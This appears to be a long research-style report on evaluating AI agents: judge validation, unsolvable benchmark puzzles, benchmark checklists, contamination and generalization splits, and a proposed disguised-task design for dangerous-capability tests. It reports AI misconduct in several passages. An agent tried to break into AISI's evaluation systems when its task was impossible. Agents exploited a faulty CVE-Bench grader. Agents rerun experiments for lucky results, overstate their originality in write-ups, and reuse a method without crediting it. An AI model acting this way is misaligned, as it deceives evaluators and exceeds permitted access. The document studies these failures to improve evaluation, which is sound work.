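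The researchers used two judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so that neither would be the only judge of a model from its own family. Another automated audit gave the labels an average of 98.3 out of 100 for how well they fit the logs, but that score also came from a model. In a more valuable check, security researchers re-examined 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solutions and 86.7% of the flags without a demonstrated attack. Because the sample is so small, the second figure probably comes from only 15 or 30 cases.

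If the humans were right whenever they disagreed with the judges, and the judges made errors at the same rates throughout, about 50 of the 770 genuine solutions would lose that status and about 20 of the 151 exposed flags would gain it. The share with a demonstrated attack would fall only from 73% to 70%, so the overall result looks fairly reliable. But about one in eight verdicts that a flag was merely exposed would be wrong, which is too many if a single challenge could decide whether a model crosses a danger threshold.

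The judges may also have been too strict, since they had no reference solutions. CAISI's reviewer models raised many false alarms, especially on CTFs, where organizers hide flags in many ways. The models became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution. Repeating the CTF-ABACUS analysis with write-ups for the judges would show how many of the 151 flags were obtained honestly after all.

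Judges can also miss cheating. AISI tested its monitor on cases people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as a minimum. It also has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results.

### Puzzles that nobody could solve

Even perfect validation can produce a wrong score if the task has no solution. The best-known example is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size and reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain point. Simulators checked the models' moves much as VAL would.

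In one puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held three people in the versions with four or more actor-agent pairs, but six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that size. According to *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen spotted the mistake. Models got zero for failing these impossible puzzles, and would have got zero even for correctly saying that they were impossible.

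The limit was already known. An older version of the puzzle has missionaries and cannibals in place of agents and actors, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are missionaries. *LLM+AL* (2025) quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who noted in 1998 that with a boat for three, five of each can cross "but not six". *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves that a smaller case, four of each with a boat for two, is impossible. It lists all 26 permitted states and works out which ones the moves connect. Only 11 are in the group connected to the starting state, and the goal isn't one of them.

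The impossibility also applies to Apple's puzzle. If a bank has any agents on it, every actor there must be with their own agent, so the actors can't outnumber the agents. Any solution for actors and agents would therefore also work for the same number of cannibals and missionaries.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the unsolvable cases invalidate the river-crossing result and repeats the test with only solvable cases. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues restricted their river-crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs. The mistake doesn't affect the other three puzzles, which can be solved at any size.

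The Tower of Hanoi raises a different problem, because its solutions can be too long for a model to write out in full. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. Apple allowed 64,000 tokens, which is fewer than two per move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* quotes a model that described the pattern and then stopped to keep its answer short. A validator that requires every move would fail this model just as it would fail one that couldn't solve the puzzle. The token limit can't explain the whole collapse in accuracy, though, because Shojaee and colleagues found that models began to reason less while still well below it. An evaluator could instead ask for a program that prints the moves, and validate its output.

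Agents' tasks can be impossible too, and an agent may respond by doing something worse than failing. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried persistently to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert.

### Checklists for benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. To prevent shortcuts, they tell developers to keep the answers out of the agent's reach and to clear everything left over from the previous task. To prevent impossible tasks, they recommend freezing the environment, so that a changed website can't break a test, and supplying a program that solves each task. If a model is used as a judge, they also ask for evidence that its judgments agree with people's.

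The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated outcome validity, seven violated task validity and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench. One of its attacks makes a database pause and infers secrets from the delay. The grader only looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere, whether or not it ran. This inflated performance by 32.5%. The researchers found another fault because agents succeeded suspiciously often at one type of attack. The agents could contact a forbidden server directly instead of tricking the website into doing so.

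*Automating ML for Science* (2026), a test in which agents try to improve published machine-learning results, follows the same checklist. A separate agent calculates the scores on data that the tested agent never sees, and another looks for cheating in the logs. The paper acknowledges that the test still lacks a comparison with human researchers.

A checklist can't guarantee that a grader will correctly grade solutions nobody has thought of. Dan and colleagues define a valid coding task as one where a solution passes if and only if it satisfies the instructions, which is the standard VAL meets for plans. They could test this only by sampling. They confirmed that, on every task, the original developers' fix passed and an empty submission failed. When they rewrote a task's instructions, an engineer who hadn't seen the original had to solve it using only the new text. Reviewing the tasks flagged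 as faulty took 23 engineers 404 hours.

### What an evaluator can borrow from VAL

The executable goal is the easiest part to copy. In a hacking challenge, the evaluator can generate a new flag for every run and put it where only a successful attack can reach it. An automatic check will then reject any flag recalled from memory or copied from an old write-up. The evaluator should also run an agent that does nothing, a test that would have exposed the fault in τ-bench immediately.

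Checks of the route are harder to copy, but planning offers a model for them. According to the manual, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, later versions of VAL can enforce trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the states a plan passes through. If a task said that C must never be on B, VAL would reject the eight-step plan with the detour and still accept the six-step one. For an agent, a server could record whether an attack reached the vulnerable part of the program before the flag came out. A judge, and a person if necessary, would then have to examine only the runs that produced the flag without first reaching that part. Those runs would include both cheating and attacks that the evaluator hadn't foreseen.

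Identifying the first faulty step, as VAL does, is also useful for failed runs. Dan and colleagues used a model to classify each failure as the fault of the agent or the task. This uncovered 39 suspect tasks that a comparison of the instructions with the tests had missed.

An evaluator can prove that an agent's task is possible by replaying a working solution in the agent's own environment, as Honarvar and colleagues did for their disguised challenges. Proving that a task is impossible usually means searching every state, which is feasible for a river crossing but not for a computer network. This matters most in tests of the most dangerous abilities, such as finding an unknown flaw in a browser. An evaluator can confirm a success by running the attack, but a failure is hard to interpret because there may have been no flaw within the agent's reach.

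## Does skill carry over to kinds of task not seen in training?

To test whether a model can plan in a domain it hasn't seen, researchers use generalization splits, in which the test tasks differ from the training tasks in a stated way. Checking plans with a validator isn't enough, because it only confirms that a plan works. Renaming the terms in a familiar domain isn't enough either, because the rules stay the same.

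### What each split rules out

In planning research, the least demanding split between training and test problems keeps the domain and changes the instance, which consists of the particular objects, starting state and goal. For example, a new arrangement of five blocks is a new instance of Blocksworld. A more demanding split tests on larger instances than those in training, such as fifty blocks after training on five. The most demanding split tests on a new domain, with its own facts and actions.

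Agent evaluators seldom know what a model was trained on, so they can't say how much a task differs from the training tasks. Instead, they usually sort tasks by who could have seen them. They may use only tasks published after the model's training ended, keep the tasks private, or conceal even the subject of the test.

| Split | What it rules out | What could still raise the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
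| New instances | Reciting a stored answer | Habits that work only in this domain |
| Larger instances | Patterns that hold only for short solutions | A method learned for this domain |
| New domain | Methods that work only in familiar domains | A resemblance to some other domain in training |
| Tasks made after training | Training on these tasks | Practice on similar tasks; answers found online during the test |
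| Private tasks | Training on these tasks and finding them online | Practice on similar tasks; leaks from earlier rounds of testing |
| Withheld subject | Practice aimed at this test | General practice that happens to cover it |

A task can be new or secret and still be of a familiar kind. Corrêa and colleagues generated new competition tasks in domains that were already public. The live CTFs that Lee and colleagues entered were newer than the models, but a new challenge may contain a well-known type of flaw.

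### The same puzzle on a smaller table

Renaming a planning problem does not make it a new kind of task. The Sussman anomaly, for example, has the same six-step solution whatever names are used, so a model that recognizes its structure does not need to learn anything new.

Now keep the usual names and suppose that the table has room for only two blocks. A and B already fill it, so the hand can lift C but can't put it on the table. The old solution fails at its second step. Trying every possible move leads to only four arrangements:

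- C on A, with B alone (the start)
- C on B, with A alone
- B on C, and C on A
- A on C, and C on B

The goal has C at the bottom, so the right answer is that no plan can reach it. A model that repeated the famous solution would be wrong, even though the problem uses only familiar names.

This is still only a variation on Blocksworld. For *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 planning domains by hand, with subjects such as a laundromat and a vertical farm. They required each domain to have "distinct planning dynamics" and note that renaming an old domain does not achieve this. They also required clear names and ruled out cryptic vocabularies like that of Mystery Blocksworld, so a model has to deal with new rules but not strange words.

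*ALPSBench* tests whether a model can write a domain file from an English description, which is a different skill from planning. The nine models tested, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, usually wrote files that a planner could use, but the resulting plans were rarely valid under the true rules. The models used the planning language well but often misdescribed how a new domain worked.

### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

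Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, directly tested transfer to new domains. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, on 40,000 solved problems from ten domains of the 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld. They then gave it 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains and 500 from two others, Rover and Briefcase, and checked every plan with VAL.

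They also trained three variants. The first used meaningless names, with a fresh set for every problem. The second used a compact plan format without timestamps, brackets or an end marker. The third used the same format, but after some ordinary training it learned from rewards based on VAL's verdicts. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model produced a valid plan.

| Version | Ten familiar domains | Blocksworld only | Maintenance only | Two new domains |
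| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 82.9 | 90 | 98 | 0 |
| Meaningless names | 71.4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Compact plans | 72.2 | 4 | 99 | 0 |
| Compact plans, rewards from VAL | 78.1 | 92 | 98 | 0 |

No version solved any of the 500 problems in the new domains. The plans were well formed and seldom violated a precondition, but they went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. By contrast, every plan that Huang and colleagues' small model wrote for a disguised domain contained an impossible step. Belcamino and colleagues' model had apparently learned to follow the rules of an unfamiliar domain but not to choose actions that lead to its goal.

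The version with meaningless names solved all 100 Blocksworld problems even though the names changed every time, so it can't have relied on familiar words. Yet it failed in a new domain. A model can therefore be unaffected by disguise in a domain it has practised and still have no planning skill that carries over to others. This version also failed every problem in the Maintenance domain, and the researchers do not know exactly why.

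One version of the model learned partly from rewards based on VAL's checks. It wrote several plans for each problem and received 1 point for a valid plan, 0.1 for one that ran but missed the goal, and −0.1 for one with an unmet precondition. After one ordinary pass through the training data and half a pass with rewards, this version reached 80.1% in the familiar domains, compared with 75.2% for the standard version after two passes. But each pass with rewards took about five times as long as an ordinary pass, so the method saved no time overall.

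The rewards also restored nearly all of the Blocksworld performance lost with the compact format. They did not improve performance on the new domains, even though the model no longer had to imitate a particular reference plan. Training by imitation therefore doesn't fully explain the failure to transfer.

### From a small planner to a frontier model

The study's main advantage is that the researchers know what they fine-tuned the model on. Rover and Briefcase were not in the fine-tuning data, but both are public planning domains, so Qwen's original training may have included them. If it did, that exposure didn't help Qwen with these tasks.

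The result shows that a model can do very well on new instances and fail completely in new domains. It does not measure the gap for a frontier model, which is far larger and has trained on a much wider range of problems. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that ten domains may be too few to teach general planning. Two test domains are also a very small sample, however many problems each contains.

Another difference is that the small model wrote out its plan without reasoning first, so once it entered a loop, it could not go back. A reasoning model can detect the loop while working through the problem and try another route before it answers.

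Frontier models do succeed in a domain much like one that defeated the small model. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 134 of the 180 tasks from the four disguised domains it never recognized, which included Rovers. But nobody outside Google knows how many Rovers problems were in Gemini's training data. A stricter test would ask frontier models for plans in unpublished, hand-made domains.

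### Private code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, built their test of programming agents with such comparisons in mind. It has three sets of tasks, each from different software projects:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Who can see the code and the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone can see both |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | The code is public; the tasks are private |
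| Commercial | 276 | 18 from start-ups | Both are private |

The open-source projects have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. Outsiders can't check whether they do, and OpenAI later found mild signs that models had memorized parts of the public set.

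Scale Labs' results page for the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones. GPT-5's score fell further, from 23.1% to 14.9%. Deng and colleagues also give GPT-5 a public score of 41.8%, but this probably comes from runs with a larger budget, so comparing it with the commercial score would greatly exaggerate the drop.

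Scale Labs presents the private set as a more realistic measure of generalization. Contamination could explain the lower scores, but so could harder projects. Scale Labs reports that every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks from some projects, while some models solved more than half of the tasks from others. Two sets drawn from different projects could therefore easily differ by several points even if no model had seen any of the code. Claude Opus 4.1's drop of 4.9 points is also small enough to be due to chance.

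The held-out set allows a fairer comparison because its makers designed it to mirror the public one. If a model does much worse on the held-out set, its developer probably trained or tuned the model on the public tasks. The comparison would not detect training on open-source code in general, since both sets come from it. Scale Labs does not plan to publish the held-out results on its public leaderboards.

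The difficulty of tasks can matter more than whether they are secret. Dan and colleagues also report results for 51 hard tasks in their repaired version of the public set. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set (94.9% compared with 93.2%), but it solved only 58.8% of the hard tasks, while Sonnet 5 solved 88.2%. The hard tasks resemble larger instances in a planning test, and the full-set average hid the difference because most of the tasks were easier.

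### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general reasoning, learned that keeping test puzzles private does not ensure that they differ much from what a model has trained on. In its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver has to infer how one coloured grid turns into another. The foundation scored models on private puzzles, but a developer could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the correct reasoning. After millions of these, little in a private puzzle would be new to the model.

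In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. The foundation's prompt represented colours as numbers without saying which number stood for which colour, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. The model had evidently learned the test's colour code in training. This shows that it was familiar with the format, but not that it had seen the private puzzles.

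ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. A model sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried not to imitate existing games. Each game has at least six levels, which combine several mechanics. A model scores higher for winning in fewer actions, measured against human players.

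The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Blocksworld and a renamed copy would fail this test, because a program that identifies actions by their preconditions and effects could solve both without any extra code. But the test is lenient. Two games whose solutions are equally long and share three quarters of their code would count as different, because a combined program would be only 37.5% shorter.

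In March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules a model has to discover by playing. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Astra also kept compact notes on what each object did and which actions to take next.

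Practice with invented games may have contributed to the rise, as similar practice apparently did with the earlier puzzles. Such practice would teach a model what sort of rules to look for, but the model would still have to work out the rules of each new game. The games are also tidier than most real tasks. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended.

The low scores at the start were partly due to the test set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI said that when the model kept its reasoning, it did better than Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%. ARC Prize itself measured the difference for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when it also kept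 its reasoning. A test on an unfamiliar task can therefore seriously underestimate an agent's ability if the agent can't remember what it has learned.

### A game that nobody names

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tries to prevent targeted practice for its *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) by not saying which game they use. The puzzles are 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best next move. Epoch AI also withholds the prompts, sample positions and transcripts.

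The game is kept secret to stop developers from collecting or generating thousands of similar positions for training. The prompts still reveal the game to the models, because they give each position as text, and a company could in principle find those prompts in its own server logs. A model may also benefit from familiarity with the original game, so a high score would show skill at a variant rather than at a wholly new kind of task.

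Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders found many of the faults in public benchmarks by examining the tasks, but nobody outside Epoch AI can examine these. Readers would have to rely on Epoch AI to notice any mistakes in an answer key.

A model's first attempt at a new task may also be a poor guide to its tenth. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of an obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI points out that this kind of learning makes it harder to establish before release whether a model is dangerous, since the model could acquire an ability later.

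### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI has also tested whether agents can do original AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to invent a better way to train a language model. The experiment compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI, and no internet access.

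GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. A more generous calculation gives 35%, but it leaves out how much the agent's method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments to get a better result by chance, and their write-ups made the methods seem more original than they were.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. It also searched the code it had received for the term "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper.

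These extra tests separate having an idea from making it work. If ideas had been the only obstacle, an agent given the paper should have matched its results. The trials with known answers are also useful because much AI research consists of applying published methods. But GPT-6 Astra's lead over the older models doesn't measure the value of memory, since Astra is also more capable. Testing the same model with and without the paper is a cleaner comparison.

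SDPO was also a demanding standard, because researchers who tried other ideas and failed probably published no paper. Human experts given the same task and budget might fall well short of it too. The experiment used a single method from a single field, so another choice could have produced a very different percentage.

### Uneven difficulty and unknown training data

All these splits compare different tasks, so a lower score on the new ones may only mean they are harder. One remedy is to test people on both sets, and another is to test an older model whose training ended before either set existed. That model can't have memorized either set, so any drop in its score gives an estimate of the difference in difficulty.

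Suppose the older model solves 40% of the old tasks and 30% of the new ones, while a newer model solves 80% and 60%. The older model's odds of success fell by about 36%. The same fall in odds would take the newer model from 80% to 72%. Its actual score is 12 points lower, which could be a sign of contamination. It could also mean that the newer model was trained more on the old kind of task. The method fails if the older model solves almost nothing in either set.

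It is even harder to establish from outside what a model saw in training. To maintain a split by date, an evaluator needs to know when each model's training data ends. *Singularity Gate*, a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning, estimates that date by asking models about dated world events. Whenever the test's maintainers add a newer model, they remove the questions it might have seen and add later ones. But a model may know little about the events of a given month and still have been trained on a few specialist papers from that month.

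Tantakoun and colleagues plan to put watermarks, or recognizable patterns of text, in their planning domains. If a new model shows signs of having learned the patterns, it was probably trained on the test. A watermark can't reveal whether a model was trained on similar problems that its developer generated. Only the developer can check for that, by searching its own training data.

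## How a dangerous-capability evaluation could combine these tests

When an agent does worse on a disguised problem, it may have lost access to a memorized answer or to the meaning that helped it reason, and disguise alone can't show which. New tasks may be harder than old ones, and a validator accepts a correct answer whether the agent remembered it or worked it out. Combining the three methods can make up for some of these weaknesses. No published evaluation seems to combine them all, so the design below is an original proposal, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

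### Four versions of each task

The agent attempts each task in its original form, with a new theme, and with random names. It also attempts a fresh task of the same kind and expected difficulty. For example, the original might be an old CTF challenge about an online shop whose search box is vulnerable to SQL injection.

| Version | What the agent sees | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | The shop, as human contestants saw it | Everything |
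| Re-themed | A library catalogue with the same flaw | The solution; names that make sense |
| Randomly renamed | The same program with meaningless names for its pages, functions and tables | The solution |
| Fresh | A new website for booking rooms, with the same type of flaw somewhere else | The skill it requires; names that make sense |

The disguise has to cover everything the agent sees, including instructions, comments and file names, because even a small clue can reveal it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited the data behind a set of biology questions, and one agent detected an edit from a file name left inside a compressed file. They now pass every file, including the unedited originals, through the same program, so the versions differ only in the intended way.

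Before testing a model, the evaluator replays a working solution on all four versions and asks people with the right skills to try a sample. Every run gets a new flag. The agent has the same tools, prompts, number of attempts and token budget in each version. Nearly all failed runs in the tests by Honarvar and colleagues exhausted their budget, so the evaluator sets one large enough that few runs do.

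The evaluation should also use a version of the model that rarely refuses. A dangerous task may look harmless in disguise, so a model that refuses the original might solve the re-themed version. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for biological and chemical risks, refusals tended to lower the scores on several tests. Anthropic took some of the scores from an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse.

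The evaluator can test the disguise on something the model has certainly memorized. Busch, Tacke and colleagues did this in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026), using atomic weights and boiling points from Wikipedia. Hiding the name of the property didn't stop the models from recalling the numbers. Stronger models could recall them even after the researchers had reversed and rescaled them, as long as the property kept its name. Recall fell to chance only when the researchers also replaced the symbols in the molecules' written formulas. For agents, an evaluator could disguise a few famous CTFs in the same way as the rest and treat the disguise as too weak if the agent still recognizes them.

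### What the gaps between versions estimate

Three comparisons matter most, and each has a possible alternative explanation.

| Comparison | What it mainly estimates | What else could cause a gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original minus re-themed | Help from familiar wording, including the memories it brings back | A new story that is harder to follow |
| Re-themed minus randomly renamed | Help from names that make sense | The effort of keeping track of strange names; odd tokenization |
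| Original minus fresh | Help from having seen this particular task | A difference in difficulty |

The fresh task is necessary because a model may recognize an old task even when the names in it have changed. A remembered solution to the shop challenge could still help with the library catalogue, so re-theming alone can fail to detect some cases where the model is recalling a solution.

Even on a new task, a model can benefit from practice on similar ones. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with school mathematics in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. A model that has seen three questions of one kind may have to reason its way through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to complete a familiar pattern. The researchers would not count this as reasoning, but an evaluator concerned with risk should still count it as a capability if real targets follow the same pattern.

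To estimate the difference in difficulty, the evaluator also tests an older model whose training ended before the public tasks appeared.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tasks in each version, once each, with the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Original | Re-themed | Randomly renamed | Fresh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model | 70% | 66% | 48% | 50% |
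| Older model | 30% | Not tested | Not tested | 22% |

The new model loses 4 points when the tasks are re-themed and another 18 when the names become meaningless. It scores 20 points lower on the fresh tasks than on the originals. The older model, which had seen neither set before, scores 8 points lower on the fresh tasks. So difficulty may account for 8 of the new model's 20 points, and familiarity with the originals for the other 12.

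This split assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. It might not, since an obstacle that stops a weak model may barely affect a strong one. Comparing the odds of success instead gives about 9 points for difficulty and 11 for familiarity. The two methods give similar results here, but they can differ a lot when one model scores close to 0% or 100%.

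Chance is a bigger problem. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points for the original version. If the original and re-themed scores were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap of 4 points would show very little.

The evaluator can measure the gap more precisely by comparing the same tasks in both versions and running each several times. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving each of three quarters of the tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest, for an average of 70%. Luck then produces a standard error in the gap of about 6 points with one run of each task per version, but only 1.9 points with ten runs, which makes a 4-point gap worth taking seriously. The 18-point gap is three times the standard error even with a single run.

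Repeated runs help less with the fresh tasks, because these are different tasks and the evaluator may by chance have written an unusually hard set. The estimated familiarity effect of 12 points combines four uncertain scores and has a standard error of about 13 points, so the true effect could easily be zero, or more than 30 points. Even with 200 tasks in each set, the standard error would be 6.5 points, although closely matching the old and new tasks would reduce it.

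Repeated runs also show how reliable a model is. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of solving each task on any one run. If the runs are independent, it has only about a 66% chance (0.96¹⁰) of solving a given task in all ten runs, so a model with a nearly perfect score on one run can still be quite inconsistent. The share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten runs is its ceiling, and the share it solves every time is its floor.

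The evaluator should report both the ceiling and the floor, because the ceiling matters when an attacker can easily retry, but the floor matters more when a single mistake would raise an alarm.

### From a pattern of scores to a risk rating

A pattern across the four versions is more informative than any single gap between two of them. The table is meant for evaluations with enough tasks and repeats to make the differences clear.

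| Pattern | Most likely explanation | What the evaluator should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four scores are similar | Success depends little on familiar names or tasks | Accept the original score |
| Only the randomly renamed score is low | The names carry useful meaning, or the strings are hard to track | Keep the rating based on the usual names |
| The original score is high and the other three are low | The model remembers these tasks | Base the rating on the fresh tasks, unless the memories would help against real targets |
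| Only the fresh score is low | The model recognizes the old tasks in disguise, or the fresh tasks are harder | Compare the older model's scores and read the logs |
| The disguised scores are low and many runs reach the token limit | The budget is too small | Repeat those runs with a larger budget |
| The fresh score is higher than the original | The original tasks have faulty graders, or the fresh ones are too easy | Check both sets before rating the model |

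A drop under disguise doesn't by itself justify lowering a risk rating. An attacker's target has its usual names, so the 48% in the example doesn't estimate what the attacker could achieve. The fresh tasks are a better guide because they are new to the model but keep sensible names. If they are 8 points harder than the originals, the model would solve about 58% of new tasks of the original difficulty. The 70% is the right figure if what the model remembers would also work on real targets, such as an attack on software that many companies still haven't updated.

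A high score on disguised tasks strengthens a warning about dangerous capability. The model succeeded without the usual names, which a real attacker would give it, so it will probably do at least as well with them. The result also makes it harder to dismiss the original score as recall. However, it adds little if the score is high only because the disguise failed to hide a famous task.

The evaluator needs to explain a gap between scores only when the explanation could change the decision. If the developer requires safeguards for any model that scores above 40%, every version in the example leads to the same decision. With a threshold of 60%, the explanation matters because the original score is above the line and the adjusted fresh score of 58% is just below it. The adjusted score has a standard error of about 11 points, so there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is over 60%.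 Since missing a dangerous model is usually much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add safeguards in this case.

### Where a disguise makes sense

Disguise works best when a task contains everything the agent needs to know, and works badly when the test is meant to measure what the agent already knows about specific named things.

| Risk area | Names an evaluator can change | Names that are part of the skill | A suitable fresh task |
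| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Those made up for a challenge | Real products, versions and standard functions | A recently discovered flaw in real software |
| AI research | Competitions, data files, a project's own code | Published methods and standard software libraries | An improvement that nobody has published |
| Autonomous operation | A company's internal tools, staff and projects | Common commands and online services | A newly built company network |
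| Biology and chemistry | Labels in a dataset that contains all the evidence | Genes, microbes, compounds and laboratory methods | Unpublished measurements |

Cyber tasks are the easiest to disguise because a program can rename code and then check that the attack still works. Honarvar and colleagues made new names from joined programming terms and from random strings in several languages. The joined terms look like real code but may mislead the agent, so an evaluator should score the two kinds separately. When the target is a real browser or operating system, an expert uses its name and version to decide which flaws to try. The evaluator should leave both unchanged and rely on recent flaws, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on Chrome's V8.

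In AI research, an evaluator can hide a task's source by rewriting its description and renaming its files. The data are harder to disguise, because a model might recognize a famous image dataset from the images themselves, and because column names such as "age" and "blood pressure" help any competent researcher decide how to treat the numbers. New research problems avoid these difficulties but require a lot of computing. Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 hours of computing to invent one training method. Running 50 tasks of that size ten times in four versions would take 6 million hours, so an evaluator would have to use a few tasks and study each attempt closely.

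Tests of autonomous operation examine whether an agent can pursue a goal for a long time without human help. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes one danger of such autonomy, in which an AI system has wide access to sensitive assets and can pursue its own goals while hiding this from its overseers. Re-theming suits these tests because real companies have internal tools with names that no model has seen, so an invented company with its own tools is both realistic and unfamiliar. Random strings would be less realistic as tool names. Common commands should keep their names because an agent would find them in a real network.

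The floor is particularly important for autonomous operation. An agent that needs 20 successful steps in a row, with a 97% chance of success at each, will finish only about 54% of the time. If unfamiliar tool names lower the chance to 93% per step, it will finish about 23% of the time. A drop under re-theming could therefore matter for the risk rating here, provided the agent would face similarly unfamiliar names in reality and couldn't correct its mistakes.

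### When the names are the knowledge

In biology and chemistry, a name often stands for a large body of facts that can't be worked out from the task. An expert can recall what a gene does from its name, but not from a label like "gene 17". According to *GenoMorph* (2026), a plain language model scored almost 40 percentage points lower on questions about genetic disease when researchers replaced the names of genes and molecules with anonymous labels. The paper describes this as reliance on memorized associations between genes and their functions, but those associations are also a large part of what a geneticist learns.

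Hiding a name can change the question. In an example from *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), a model correctly named the United Kingdom as the European country with the most Nobel laureates in science. When a numbered placeholder replaced "Europe", the model answered with a made-up placeholder. Nobody could be sure of the right answer to the second question, so the error doesn't measure the model's knowledge.

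Chemical notation poses a similar problem. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string, and the same molecule can have several correct strings. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports that models became less accurate when given unusual but equivalent strings. In *ChemInsight* (2026), models correctly translated compounds' common names into SMILES only 29% to 57% of the time. A disguise that swaps one notation for another therefore also tests whether the model can read the new notation.

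Busch and colleagues studied how much disguising a problem affects models' predictions. They gave nine models up to 1,000 example molecules, each with a measured property, and asked them to predict that property for new molecules. Then they removed information in stages, until the models saw only a "sample property", altered numbers and formulas written in substitute symbols. They measured the correlation between predictions and true values, where 1 is a perfect match.

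For solubility in water, the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 0.96 to 0.92. For lipophilicity, a measure of how well a substance dissolves in fat compared with water, it fell from 0.72 to 0.35. Busch and colleagues suggest that a drop this large indicates contamination or shallow shortcuts, but they found little sign of memorization when they checked for it. Without examples to learn from, the models matched the published lipophilicity values to three digits only 0.33% of the time, compared with at least 95% for atomic weights. The models probably did worse because they could no longer use general chemical knowledge, although the check can't rule out vaguer memories of the values.

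The disguise sometimes helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation on a third property, the energy that holds a molecule together, rose from about 0.06 to 0.44 when the task was fully disguised. Busch and colleagues think that the model's prior assumptions about this property were misleading, and that the property's large negative values may also have hurt its predictions. An evaluator who tested only the original version would have underestimated how well the model could learn from data.

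### Changing the data instead of the names

Zhang and Li found a way to test, without hiding any names, whether an agent uses the evidence it is given. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with the data needed to answer it. One question asks which of four genes identifies a certain type of cell in human tendons. They made one version of the data without the evidence for the right answer and another in which the evidence supported a different answer. A statistical check confirmed each change.

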